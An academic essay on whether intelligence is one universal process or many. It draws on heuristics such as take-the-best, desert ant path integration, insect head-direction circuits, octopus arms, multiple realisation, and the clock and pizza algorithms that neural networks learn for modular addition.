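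Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger answer to Hassabis's point about Turing machines. Even if brains are approximately universal computers, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention, so what someone could learn with unlimited amounts of each tells us little about what they can learn in a lifetime. A 1980s home computer could also run any program if we kept adding memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Being able to run every program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one. In the example with three inputs, extra time and memory wouldn't help anyone guess the label of C.

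They go further and say that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, which is true of any finite learner. Take rules that sort cases into two groups on the basis of thirty yes-or-no facts. There are about a billion possible cases, so the number of possible rules is two to the power of about a billion. Nearly all of these rules have no description much shorter than a list of the billion answers. No finite learner could master more than a tiny fraction of them, so a person, a thermostat and any future AI system would all score practically zero on this measure of generality. It therefore doesn't measure what LeCun and Hassabis disagree about.

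Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because spreading the energy over infinitely many would leave each task a share approaching zero. This would follow if every task needed its own supply, but a child who learns to add by carrying digits can then solve infinitely many sums without learning each one separately. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they also describe "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in the same network and performance on each gets worse. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks.

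Finite resources seem to rule out being the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that one job. They expect a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. But suppose a generalist scores 90% on each of a hundred tasks, while a hundred specialists each score 95% on one task and zero on the others. The generalist isn't the best at any task, but it is far more general than any of the specialists. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues note that solving the hardest planning problems takes prohibitive resources, but a planner may fail on those and still cope with most of the problems it meets.

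They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, and they leave open what makes a task useful. This target is very broad for a paper that favours specialisation. A system that met it would be general by Hassabis's definition for most practical purposes, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

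Researchers also disagree about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one architecture will be enough and expect a collection of different models, partly because they see the brain as "a system of systems". Their view combines realism and pluralism, since they would rank systems on a single scale of learning speed but expect the highest-ranked system to contain many processes.

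### Guessing the size of German cities

Work on ecological rationality gives pluralists a better argument than the no-free-lunch theorems, because it concerns problems that people actually face. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe ecological rationality as the study of the environments in which a strategy succeeds or fails, and why. The strategies are heuristics, simple rules that ignore some available information.

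The best-known example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested on questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who uses it goes through these steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, think of the best available cue, meaning the feature that most reliably goes with a larger population.
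3. If you know that one city has this feature, and don't know that the other has it too, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise, try the next best cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

The "validity" of a cue is how often it is right when it separates two cities. If only one city has a football team in the top league, that city is the larger one 87% of the time. Being the national capital is a perfect cue but separates only 2% of pairs. Whether a city was in East Germany is a poor cue, right only 51% of the time.

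Take-the-best is unusual because nothing can outweigh the deciding cue. If Hamburg had the football team and all the weaker cues favoured Cologne, the answer would still be Hamburg. Standard statistical methods let many weak cues together outweigh a strong one.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a contest on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people who had heard of none, some or all of the cities and knew varying amounts about them, and asked each about all 3,403 pairs. Colleagues in statistics and economics had suggested rival methods that use every cue. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, and weighted tallying gives more reliable cues more points. Two linear models also subtract points for features that a city is known to lack. Multiple regression calculates the weights that best fit the data, allowing for overlap between cues.

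| Method | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Tallying | 65.6% |
| Linear model with weights | 62.3% |
| Linear model with equal weights | 62.1% |

Take-the-best matched the accuracy of the best competing method with less than a third of the information. It looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the other methods always looked up all 20. A version that checked the cues in random order still scored 64.7%.

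The linear models did badly because most cities lack most of the features, so a city someone knew well could score lower than one they had never heard of. This has little to do with using too much information. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models follow the recognition rule too, the gap disappeared. The contest also used only one environment and didn't test how well the methods predict new cases. Regression's weights were calculated from the actual populations of the cities it was tested on, which should have helped it.

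Some of the simulated people did better when they knew less. Someone who has heard of half of the German cities, but knows nothing else about them, recognises exactly one city in about half of the pairs. Choosing that city as the larger is right 80% of the time, because people tend to have heard of large cities. In the other half of the pairs they guess and are right 50% of the time, which gives 65% overall. Someone who has heard of every city, but knows nothing else about them, can only guess, and scores 50%.

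### Why ignoring information can help

Heuristics can also do better than flexible methods because flexible methods overfit, picking up accidents in their examples along with the real patterns. The accidents don't recur in new cases. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) illustrates this with house prices. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and the age of the house. Take-the-best did better than regression on new pairs after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100.

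Regression must estimate ten weights, and 20 comparisons are too few to do that reliably. A different 20 might produce quite different weights. Statisticians call this sensitivity "variance", and call the errors that come from a method's fixed assumptions "bias". Take-the-best has more bias because it ignores how the cues overlap, but it has less variance. When data are scarce, the lower variance can outweigh the extra bias. As data accumulate, the variance of regression falls, while the bias of take-the-best stays the same.

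Pluralists can take this as evidence that rationality depends on the environment, since the same rule does better than the other method with 20 examples but worse with 100.

### One principle behind many heuristics

Realists can reply that a single principle explains when each heuristic works. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed a version of this idea called resource-rational analysis. They ask which strategy would be best for a mind that can perform only certain operations, each of which takes time and effort. The best strategy is the one whose expected benefit exceeds the time and effort of computing it by the largest margin. Researchers work out this strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions about the mind's limits if the two don't match.

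When people estimate an unknown quantity, they often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. This well-known bias may be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose the starting number is off by 16, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of making an adjustment is as bad as an error of 3. The first adjustment reduces the error by 8 and the second by 4. The third would reduce it by only 2, which isn't worth the effort, so a rational person stops with an error of 4. If the effort were only as bad as an error of 1.5, the third adjustment would be worth making and the person would stop with an error of 2. The same principle therefore recommends different behaviour depending on how much effort thinking takes.

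The approach is perhaps too flexible, because almost any behaviour will look optimal under some assumption about how much effort thinking takes. It has more difficulty with cases in which expectations seem to push people the wrong way. If someone lifts two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. Experience should lead them to expect the larger one to be heavier, and an ideal reasoner's judgement would lean towards that expectation. It is hard to see how saving effort would make people's judgement lean the other way.

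Parpart and colleagues offer a unification that they can prove. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X contains the cues for all the training comparisons and y contains the right answers. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the examples, and the second penalises large weights. The number θ sets the strength of the penalty, and when θ is zero the result is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, which is what the learner expects of the weights before seeing any examples.

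Their own model also assumes that the learner knows which way each cue points, and it averages over all the weights that remain plausible after the examples. As the prior gets stronger, the examples matter less. In the limit they don't matter at all, so every cue keeps the same average weight, and adding up equally weighted cues is tallying. A second model has a prior that suppresses information about how the cues overlap. When that prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its own record, and a learner who then follows the single strongest cue is using take-the-best.

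A continuum of models that use all the information but give less weight to some of it lies between ordinary regression and each heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested both models on 20 datasets from earlier comparisons of heuristics with regression, on topics from the fertility of fish to high-school dropout. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20. This counts against Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if these took no time or effort. According to Parpart and colleagues, heuristics succeed because their assumptions are roughly right, and a method that applies the same assumptions less rigidly will usually do better.

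The proof is about answers, not the steps that lead to them. Someone who thinks of one cue and stops gives the same answers as an ideal reasoner with an extreme prior, but does far less work. In Marr's terms, the proof unifies the heuristics at the computational level, but their algorithms still differ. Parpart and colleagues don't claim to know which algorithms the brain uses. People may rely on heuristics as substitutes that take less work than the intermediate models, or they may use the intermediate models and only appear to rely on heuristics.

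Parpart and colleagues' derivation of take-the-best also needs a rule, separate from the prior, that the learner follows the single strongest cue. If the learner goes with the majority of the cues instead, the same prior leads to tallying.

*Free Energy Heuristics (2026)* derives the same heuristics from a different theory, active inference, in which perception and action both serve to minimise free energy, roughly a measure of surprise. It derives take-the-best for an agent that is uncertain how reliable its information is, and tallying for the case where all cues are equally valid. If both theories can produce these heuristics, deriving them is weak evidence that the mind works as either theory describes. Better evidence would come from a case where the theories predict different behaviour.

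### What stays plural

A pluralist can accept that one principle explains all the heuristics and still say that intelligence consists of the heuristics. Gigerenzer compares the mind to a toolbox, with different tools for different classes of problems. The principle "use whatever works best here, given the time and effort it takes" may be true of every heuristic, but it doesn't describe how any of them works, so someone who knew only the principle couldn't guess the size of a German city.

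Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of assumptions that someone has chosen for the problem. The algorithm can stay the same everywhere while the model changes from one problem to the next. They justify cross-validation this way, as a good procedure relative to the models it has to choose from. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to such algorithms, because they cover only methods that take nothing but data. This view leaves room for both realism about a common procedure and pluralism about the assumptions it uses.

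However, something has to choose which model or specialised tool to use, and realists may want to call that the universal process. Formally, a set of specialised tools combined with a selector is a single method. Choosing well also needs surprisingly little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that cross-validation could pick among 100 million candidate methods with only 20,000 test cases. With more than 99% probability, the chosen method's error rate on new cases of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

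Whether that makes it a single process in any interesting sense depends on where the tools come from. If evolution or an engineer supplied them all, the selector is a minor part of the system and most of the intelligence lies in the tools. If the procedure that selects tools also builds new ones from experience, the realist has a much better case. We can't tell from the German-cities contest which is true of people, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave their simulated people the strategies ready-made.

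The unifying principle is also little help in ranking systems. A desert ant might make almost perfect use of a tiny brain while a person wastes much of a large one. If we score systems by how well they use what they have, the ant could score higher. If we score them by results, we again have to choose weights for the tasks, and resource-rational analysis doesn't determine what they should be.

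## Whether different animals solve the same problem

The desert ant is also Oldenburg and colleagues' first example of how intelligence belongs to a particular place. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia and searches alone for dead arthropods, often hundreds of metres from its nest. It wanders on the way out and then runs almost straight home. Realists say the ant and a lost hiker face the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, and solve it with different equipment. Pluralists say the two face different problems because they are different agents in different environments.

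### How a desert ant gets home

The ant relies mainly on path integration, keeping a running total of its movements. Suppose it walks 6 m east and then 8 m north. By Pythagoras, the nest is now √(6² + 8²) = 10 m away, about 37 degrees west of south (the angle whose tangent is 6/8). A real journey has many short stretches instead of two, but the calculation is the same. The ant needs to know the direction and length of each stretch, but nothing about the landscape.

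Desert ants use the wind, the earth's magnetic field and light from the sky to tell direction, according to the review *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*. They judge distance from their own strides and the movement of the scene past their eyes. Strides seem to matter more, since ants still judge distance correctly in complete darkness.

Biologists had suspected since 1904 that ants measure distance by their steps, but the decisive test came in 2006. The experimenters trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants there, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut others' legs to stumps. They put each ant in a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running and began to search for the nest. Ants with normal legs typically searched at 10.20 m.

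| | Legs changed at the feeder | Same changed legs out and back |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The obvious explanation is that an ant takes as many strides home as it took on the way out, so longer strides carry it too far. This fits the results for stumps well, since they shortened strides by a third, which predicts a search at about 6.8 m. It fits the results for stilts less well, since they lengthened strides by only 14%, which predicts about 11.6 m. The experimenters predicted 14.25 m by assuming that ants on stilts walk faster and therefore take even longer strides, but the ants they timed were slightly slower than normal. A follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a stride integrator that allows for stride length and walking speed, so "step counter" is only a rough description.

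The right-hand column, which shows ants that made both journeys on stilts or stumps, matters more to the dispute between realists and pluralists. These ants searched in about the right place. Leg length therefore sets the unit in which an ant measures distance, but the calculation works in any unit that stays the same on both journeys.

### What smell does and doesn't explain

At one point Oldenburg and colleagues deny that ants plan paths at all, and describe them as "following chemical gradients" because evolution happened to favour it. Many ants do follow scent trails, but the desert ants discussed here don't. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* explains that scattered food and intense heat make trails unsuitable on the salt pans. The description looks like a slip, since they describe the same ants correctly a little earlier.

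Smell does help at the end, when the ant follows a plume of carbon dioxide into the nest entrance. Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden (2013) report in *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant* that homing ants respond to these plumes only when path integration indicates that they are near home. The ants can't tell their own nest's plume from a foreign one, and walking into a foreign nest is dangerous. They follow food smells, which are harmless, wherever they meet them.

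The correction weakens the pluralist's case. An animal that climbs a chemical gradient only has to sense where the smell is stronger, so we can describe everything it does without mentioning its nest. It is much harder to leave out the nest when describing an ant on stilts that searches 5 m too far along an empty channel. Nothing at that spot attracts the ant, which searches there because of how far the nest was from the feeder. It is also harder to leave out the nest when an ant ignores a plume 50 m from home. In these cases "getting back to the nest" helps to explain what the ant does, so it isn't just a human goal that we have projected onto it.

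A pluralist could still say that the ant simply runs until an internal tally reaches zero, and that "home" is our word for what is usually there. But the tally is useful only because the nest is usually there, which is presumably why ants evolved to keep a tally.

Animals in different habitats seem to combine many of the same navigation methods in different proportions. Oldenburg and colleagues also argue that the ant's method, path integration, would be "catastrophically suboptimal" in a forest, where animals use landmarks, but this contrast is too sharp. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* lists crabs, spiders, birds and people among the animals that use path integration. Desert ants use landmarks too. *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* describes how they memorise views around the nest, and how colonies on the barest salt pans build taller hills to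 mark the entrance.

### Rings in the brain

If the ant and the hiker do share a problem, we can ask how much of the solution they share. Most of the evidence about insect circuits comes from species other than ants. In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) recorded from bee neurons, some of which signal direction from the polarisation of skylight and others speed from visual movement. Both kinds converge in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, and Stone and colleagues proposed a full circuit for path integration there.

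*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes two sets of cells in the model. One represents the current heading along eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and the other accumulates speed, depending on the heading. In simplified form, the bee has eight counters. Flying straight along a counter's direction adds the full distance to it, flying at 45 degrees adds about 71%, flying at right angles adds nothing, and flying away subtracts. For the journey of 6 m east and 8 m north, the counters would read as follows.

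| | E | NE | N | NW | W | SW | S | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 m east | 6 | 4.2 | 0 | −4.2 | −6 | −4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| After 8 m north | 6 | 9.9 | 8 | 1.4 | −6 | −9.9 | −8 | −1.4 |

The final row traces a wave with a height of 10 and a peak 37 degrees east of north, so home is 10 m away in the opposite direction. This method gives the same answer as Pythagoras's theorem by different steps. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would have to count up and down from some baseline.)

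The heading signal comes from a circuit called a ring attractor. In fruit flies, groups of cells act as if they were arranged in a circle. Each group excites its neighbours and, through other cells, suppresses the groups on the far side, so only one patch of the circle can be active at a time. The patch moves around as the fly turns, and it persists when the fly walks in the dark. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, point out that this circuit closely resembles one that theorists had proposed for the head-direction cells of rats, each of which fires when the rat faces a particular way.

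Even among insects the wiring varies. Pisokas and colleagues simulated the circuits of the fruit fly and the desert locust, and both worked as ring attractors. In the fly, inhibition is equally strong all around the ring, which lets the signal follow fast turns. In the locust, it is weaker between neighbours, and extra feedback connections make the signal steadier when the input is noisy. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (Gillet, Sayre and colleagues, 2026) traces the heading cells of six species, including the desert locust, an earwig and an army ant. The cells were so alike in shape, number and layout that the type probably arose more than 400 million years ago. But a feedback loop that runs directly between two cell types in a sweat bee passes through a third type in the fly.

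Besides a compass, rodents have place cells, which fire in particular spots, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells in 2005, and many neuroscientists think that path integration helps to produce the lattice. *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents* notes that both rats and cockroaches have neurons whose firing rises in proportion to speed. Researchers disagree about whether insects have anything like a mammal's map. In the model presented in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023), path integration turns the direction of a goal into a location, which helps a simulated insect approach a target that it senses only now and then.

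In Marr's terms, insects and rodents solve the same problem at the computational level, since both keep track of heading and add up their movements. They differ at the level of implementation, where even the fly and the bee differ. At the algorithmic level, both may store heading as a patch of activity that moves around a ring. But the bee model stores a single arrow from the nest, while grid cells mark many positions at once, and a further step has to turn their activity into a direction home. Marr's framework also doesn't determine whether the fly and the locust run two algorithms or one algorithm with different settings.

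### Whether the observer invents the problem

Oldenburg and colleagues' pluralist dismisses even the agreement at the computational level as something the analyst has constructed. This pluralist argues that context is part of what cognition is, so the ant's body and its salt pan are part of its cognition, as a board and rules are part of chess.

Enactivists developed the fullest version of this idea. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that what counts as an animal's world depends on what the animal can do, and that the animal doesn't build an inner picture of a ready-made world. Thompson later used the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar molecules would exist without the bacterium, but they are food only because the bacterium can digest them.

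The example shows that problems depend on what an animal needs, but different animals can have the same need. Sugar, for instance, is food for a great many creatures. Many animals also need to find their way home. If an ant and a clockwork toy each move 6 m east and 8 m north, both end up 10 m from where they started, but only the ant has to get back to a nest. Bees and hamsters have to get back to a nest too, so they share the ant's problem.

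Critics of enactivism, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, also object to the inference that because cognition depends on the body and environment, they are part of it. An ant's compass depends on polarised light, but that alone doesn't make the sky part of the ant's mind. The stilts experiment suggests that at least one piece of context can be separated from the ant's calculation. Leg length affects an ant's behaviour as directly as any part of its body could, yet ants with three different leg lengths all made the same calculation.

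Realists also appeal to physics, which has universal laws even though complicated things emerge from simple ones. Oldenburg and colleagues' pluralist replies that physical laws govern simple interactions that build up into complex ones, whereas goals and meanings may exist only in particular bodies and surroundings. The analogy therefore assumes that intelligence has universal building blocks, which is what the two sides disagree about. This objection seems right, but the realist can say that ants and bees share the problem of path integration without the analogy, using only some geometry and the fact that both have nests. The analogy matters for the much larger claim that all intelligence follows one set of principles.

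### What counts as the system

Octopuses raise a different difficulty, because it isn't obvious what we should compare with what. Well over half of an octopus's neurons are outside its central brain, most of them in its arms. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists must either deny that the processing in the arms is intelligence or admit that intelligence doesn't reduce to a central algorithm. Realists can answer that a single process may be spread over many places, just as one calculation can run on many computers. Pluralists think this answer already assumes that we can separate the process from the body.

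In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerve connections between an octopus's arm and its brain. When they stimulated the arm, it still extended almost normally, with a bend travelling towards the tip, so the arm evidently contains its own program for this movement. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze in which a single arm had to reach food that the animal could see but the arm couldn't detect by touch or taste. Octopuses learned to do it, so the brain can use vision to guide an arm.

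So the system can be just the arm when the task is extending it, but for the maze it has to include the eyes and the brain. This is awkward for both sides. Oldenburg and colleagues' pluralist says that extracting an algorithm from an octopus is like extracting "the wetness algorithm" from water, but Sumbre's group did isolate one procedure by cutting it off from the rest. The realist can't assume that each animal runs a single process that we could score for quality. If an octopus reaches well because its arms are good, even though its brain is mediocre, a single score for "the octopus" would not show this.

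### When two mechanisms are the same kind of thing

Philosophers have discussed a similar question, known as the problem of multiple realisation, since the 1960s. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mental states can't be identical to brain states. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and the physical states behind their hunger differ, then hunger isn't either of those physical states. Putnam instead identified mental states by what causes them and what they cause. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. For example, economists can state general laws about money even though coins, notes and cheques have little in common physically.

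This supports one half of realism, since it allows the same process to exist in very different bodies. But critics have questioned how often that happens. Lawrence Shapiro compared two otherwise identical corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. They pull a cork in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. A corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's corkscrew with one are better candidates for different realisations. By this standard, silicon and neurons need not count as different realisations, but the fly's and the locust's rings might, because their wiring affects how they perform.

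William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers had made multiple realisation look common by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. "Hunger" and "visual cortex" are both coarse terms that apply to many species. Described finely, the species may share neither the mental state nor the brain area. Similarly, the fly and the locust have one ability with two mechanisms only if we describe the ability coarsely and the mechanisms finely. If we describe both finely, there are two mechanisms but also two slightly different abilities, because the fly's sense of direction is fast and the locust's is steady. If we describe both coarsely, there is one ability and one mechanism, a ring.

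Jaegwon Kim's objection is more serious for realists. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn little about "jade" in general from testing samples of jadeite. If an ability has unrelated mechanisms in different species, findings about it in one species may not hold for another, in which case a common name would be of little use to science.

In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, Boyle (2023) uses that test of usefulness to explain what such disputes are about. One example is rats that free a trapped cage-mate, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Optimists call this empathy. Sceptics reply that the rat may only want to end its own distress, and optimists answer that much human empathy would not meet such a strict standard. Both sides have the same data, and the argument makes no progress.

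Boyle suggests asking whether the rat's capacity and ours belong to the same natural kind. Following the philosopher P. D. Magnus, Boyle takes natural kinds to be the categories a field of science needs to explain and predict well. The answer can differ between fields. The bears of Alaska's ABC islands descend from polar bears and brown bears, and can breed with both. Geneticists have reason to count them as polar bears, but ecologists don't, because the bears are brown and live like brown bears. Similarly, someone studying disorders of human empathy needs a category based on shared biology, while someone studying how evolution produces similar capacities in unrelated species needs one based on similar selection pressures.

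Path integration fits this account well. A doctor who studies why patients with dementia get lost can learn a good deal from the rat's grid cells and probably little from a bee's central complex. For a biologist who studies how animals find their way back to their nests, the ant, the bee and the rat belong in the same category.

Oldenburg and colleagues offer a choice between a problem that exists independently of any particular agent and one that an observer imposes. They cite Boyle to explain what a natural kind is, but Boyle's view allows a third position, which they overlook. For Boyle, our interests determine which field we work in but not which categories succeed there. We could choose to study homing and still find out that "path integration" was a bad category.

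### Evidence for a shared problem

We can find that out by experiment, because an animal that uses path integration will sometimes behave differently from one that gets home another way. When the experimenters moved their unaltered ants to a channel with no nest in it, the ants ran about 10 m and started searching. An ant that relied on a scent trail would have had nothing to follow. If animals of two species are moved in this way and both head for where home would have been, that is good evidence that both are adding up their movements, even if their neural circuits differ.

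Homing errors provide more evidence of a shared computation. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* reports that mice returning to their home base in the dark missed it by more after longer searches. In the light, when they could use landmarks to correct themselves, there was no significant relation. Desert ants in one study missed by a median of 1.27 m after a 5 m journey and 2.45 m after a 10 m one. But any system that adds up imperfect measurements will drift, so growing errors are not much evidence about which algorithm the animals use.

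Distinctive mistakes would be better evidence of a shared algorithm. After a journey with two legs, ants tend to turn slightly too far when they head for home. *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents* reproduces their errors by letting the running total slowly decay, so that earlier stretches count for less. If a tenth of the 6 m eastward leg had faded, the ant's total would be 5.4 m east and 8 m north. It would head 34 degrees west of south instead of 37, and cross its outward path 60 cm from the nest.

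Scherer, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration*, mention that spiders, bees, hamsters and dogs overshoot too. These animals could share a leaky total. Or overshooting could be useful, because the animal crosses its outward path and meets landmarks it has already seen, in which case different algorithms might have evolved to produce the same error. Across 12 studies with 275 participants, people turned too far by an average of 10.6 degrees, but in every study with an average overshoot, between 7% and 56% of participants turned too little. Scherer and colleagues also found that individuals have lasting biases to the left or right, which disappear when researchers average over everyone. If people differ this much from one another, comparing their average error with an average ant's is a poor way to tell whether people and ants solve the problem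 the same way.

Researchers can also start from the problem and work towards the animal. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* derives the circuit that would encode heading with the least noise, and finds that it matches the data from insects. We would expect this match if insects face a problem that can be stated without mentioning insects. It would be more convincing if the derivation had come before the data, because theorists who already know the wiring may settle on assumptions that lead to it. A good test would be to predict the circuit of an animal in which nobody has mapped it, preferably one only distantly related to insects. The fly and the earwig could have similar ring circuits simply because they inherited them, whereas similar circuits that evolved separately would suggest that the problem itself tends to lead to that solution.

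The case for a shared problem is strong here because "path integration" is a specific description that an animal can fail to fit. Ants that follow scent trails home without keeping a running total, for example, don't fit it. It is much harder to find behaviour that doesn't fit the realist's universal objective of maximising expected value, because, as with resource-rational analysis, we can usually adjust the assumed values and costs until the behaviour fits. To support realism about intelligence as a whole, that objective would have to pass tests as demanding as the ones for path integration, across abilities as different as navigation, tool use and social learning.

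## Whether neural networks arrive at the same computation

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test of the realist's ontological claim. Researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them, and run the network again. They can also train hundreds of networks on one problem and see whether the networks all solve it the same way.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied problem is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock and argued that the networks learned at least two different algorithms.

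Both algorithms begin by giving each number a position on a circle, like the hours on a dial. The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, then adds angles. On a 12-hour dial each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is 1 o'clock. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs a rule from trigonometry:

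cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

This means multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Transformers can do it with attention, which controls how much the network draws on each part of its input.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually falls inside the dial. For all pairs with the same answer, these midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Six pairs of different hours add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock:

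| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre (edge = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | Between 12 and 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | Between 12 and 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | Between 12 and 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | Between 6 and 7 | 0.26 |
| 8 and 5 | Between 6 and 7 | 0.71 |
| 7 and 6 | Between 6 and 7 | 0.97 |

The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, that is, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so the network needs to ignore minus signs, which is easier for ordinary artificial neurons than multiplication.

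The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A 59-hour dial has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

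This weakness helps tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the right answer's score should exceed the others by less when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while in a clock network the distance should make no difference. In a network with its attention switched off, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A standard transformer behaved more like a clock. As the experimenters increased attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

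Many networks did neither. Only 34% of one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. The cut-off for a circle was strict, but some of the networks that missed it had arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, so how often it appears may depend on the details of training.

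### One algorithm underneath

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a sum on a large dial into sums on smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can work out 10 + 3 on a 12-hour dial by using a 3-hour dial and a 4-hour dial. Dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 on a 4-hour dial. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer on the 12-hour dial.

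A 59-hour dial doesn't split like this because 59 is prime, and McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use a looser method. Each group of neurons follows a wave that rises and falls a fixed number of times around the dial, so it favours a broad set of candidate answers that includes the right one. Other groups follow different waves and favour different sets, and the right answer is the one that all the groups strongly favour. The theory predicts that the number of different waves a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in the clocks, pizzas and simpler networks they tested.

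They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a maze by checking every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. Two programs can both do breadth-first search even if they store the list of places differently and run quite different machine code.

The number of algorithms therefore depends on the level of description. At Marr's computational level, the networks are trivially the same, because the experimenters trained them all to give the same answers. The networks all use one algorithm to narrow down the candidates, but they use at least two to combine two positions on a circle. At the level of individual connections, almost every network is different.

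The shared algorithm, like path integration in animals, is a description that a system can fail to fit. A network could have memorised all 3,481 sums without using any waves. Networks that have a single hidden layer and can't learn their own coordinates for the numbers are a partial exception. They use about half as many waves as there are hours on the dial, far more than the logarithmic prediction. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or learned coordinates changes this.

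Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the difference between clocks and pizzas isn't real. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention. In both, the signals for each wave formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the ring a true clock would form. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed the surface of a doughnut, so a network's design can still affect its solution. And a shared shape in one layer doesn't obviously explain the clear differences that Zhong and colleagues had found between the two networks' outputs.

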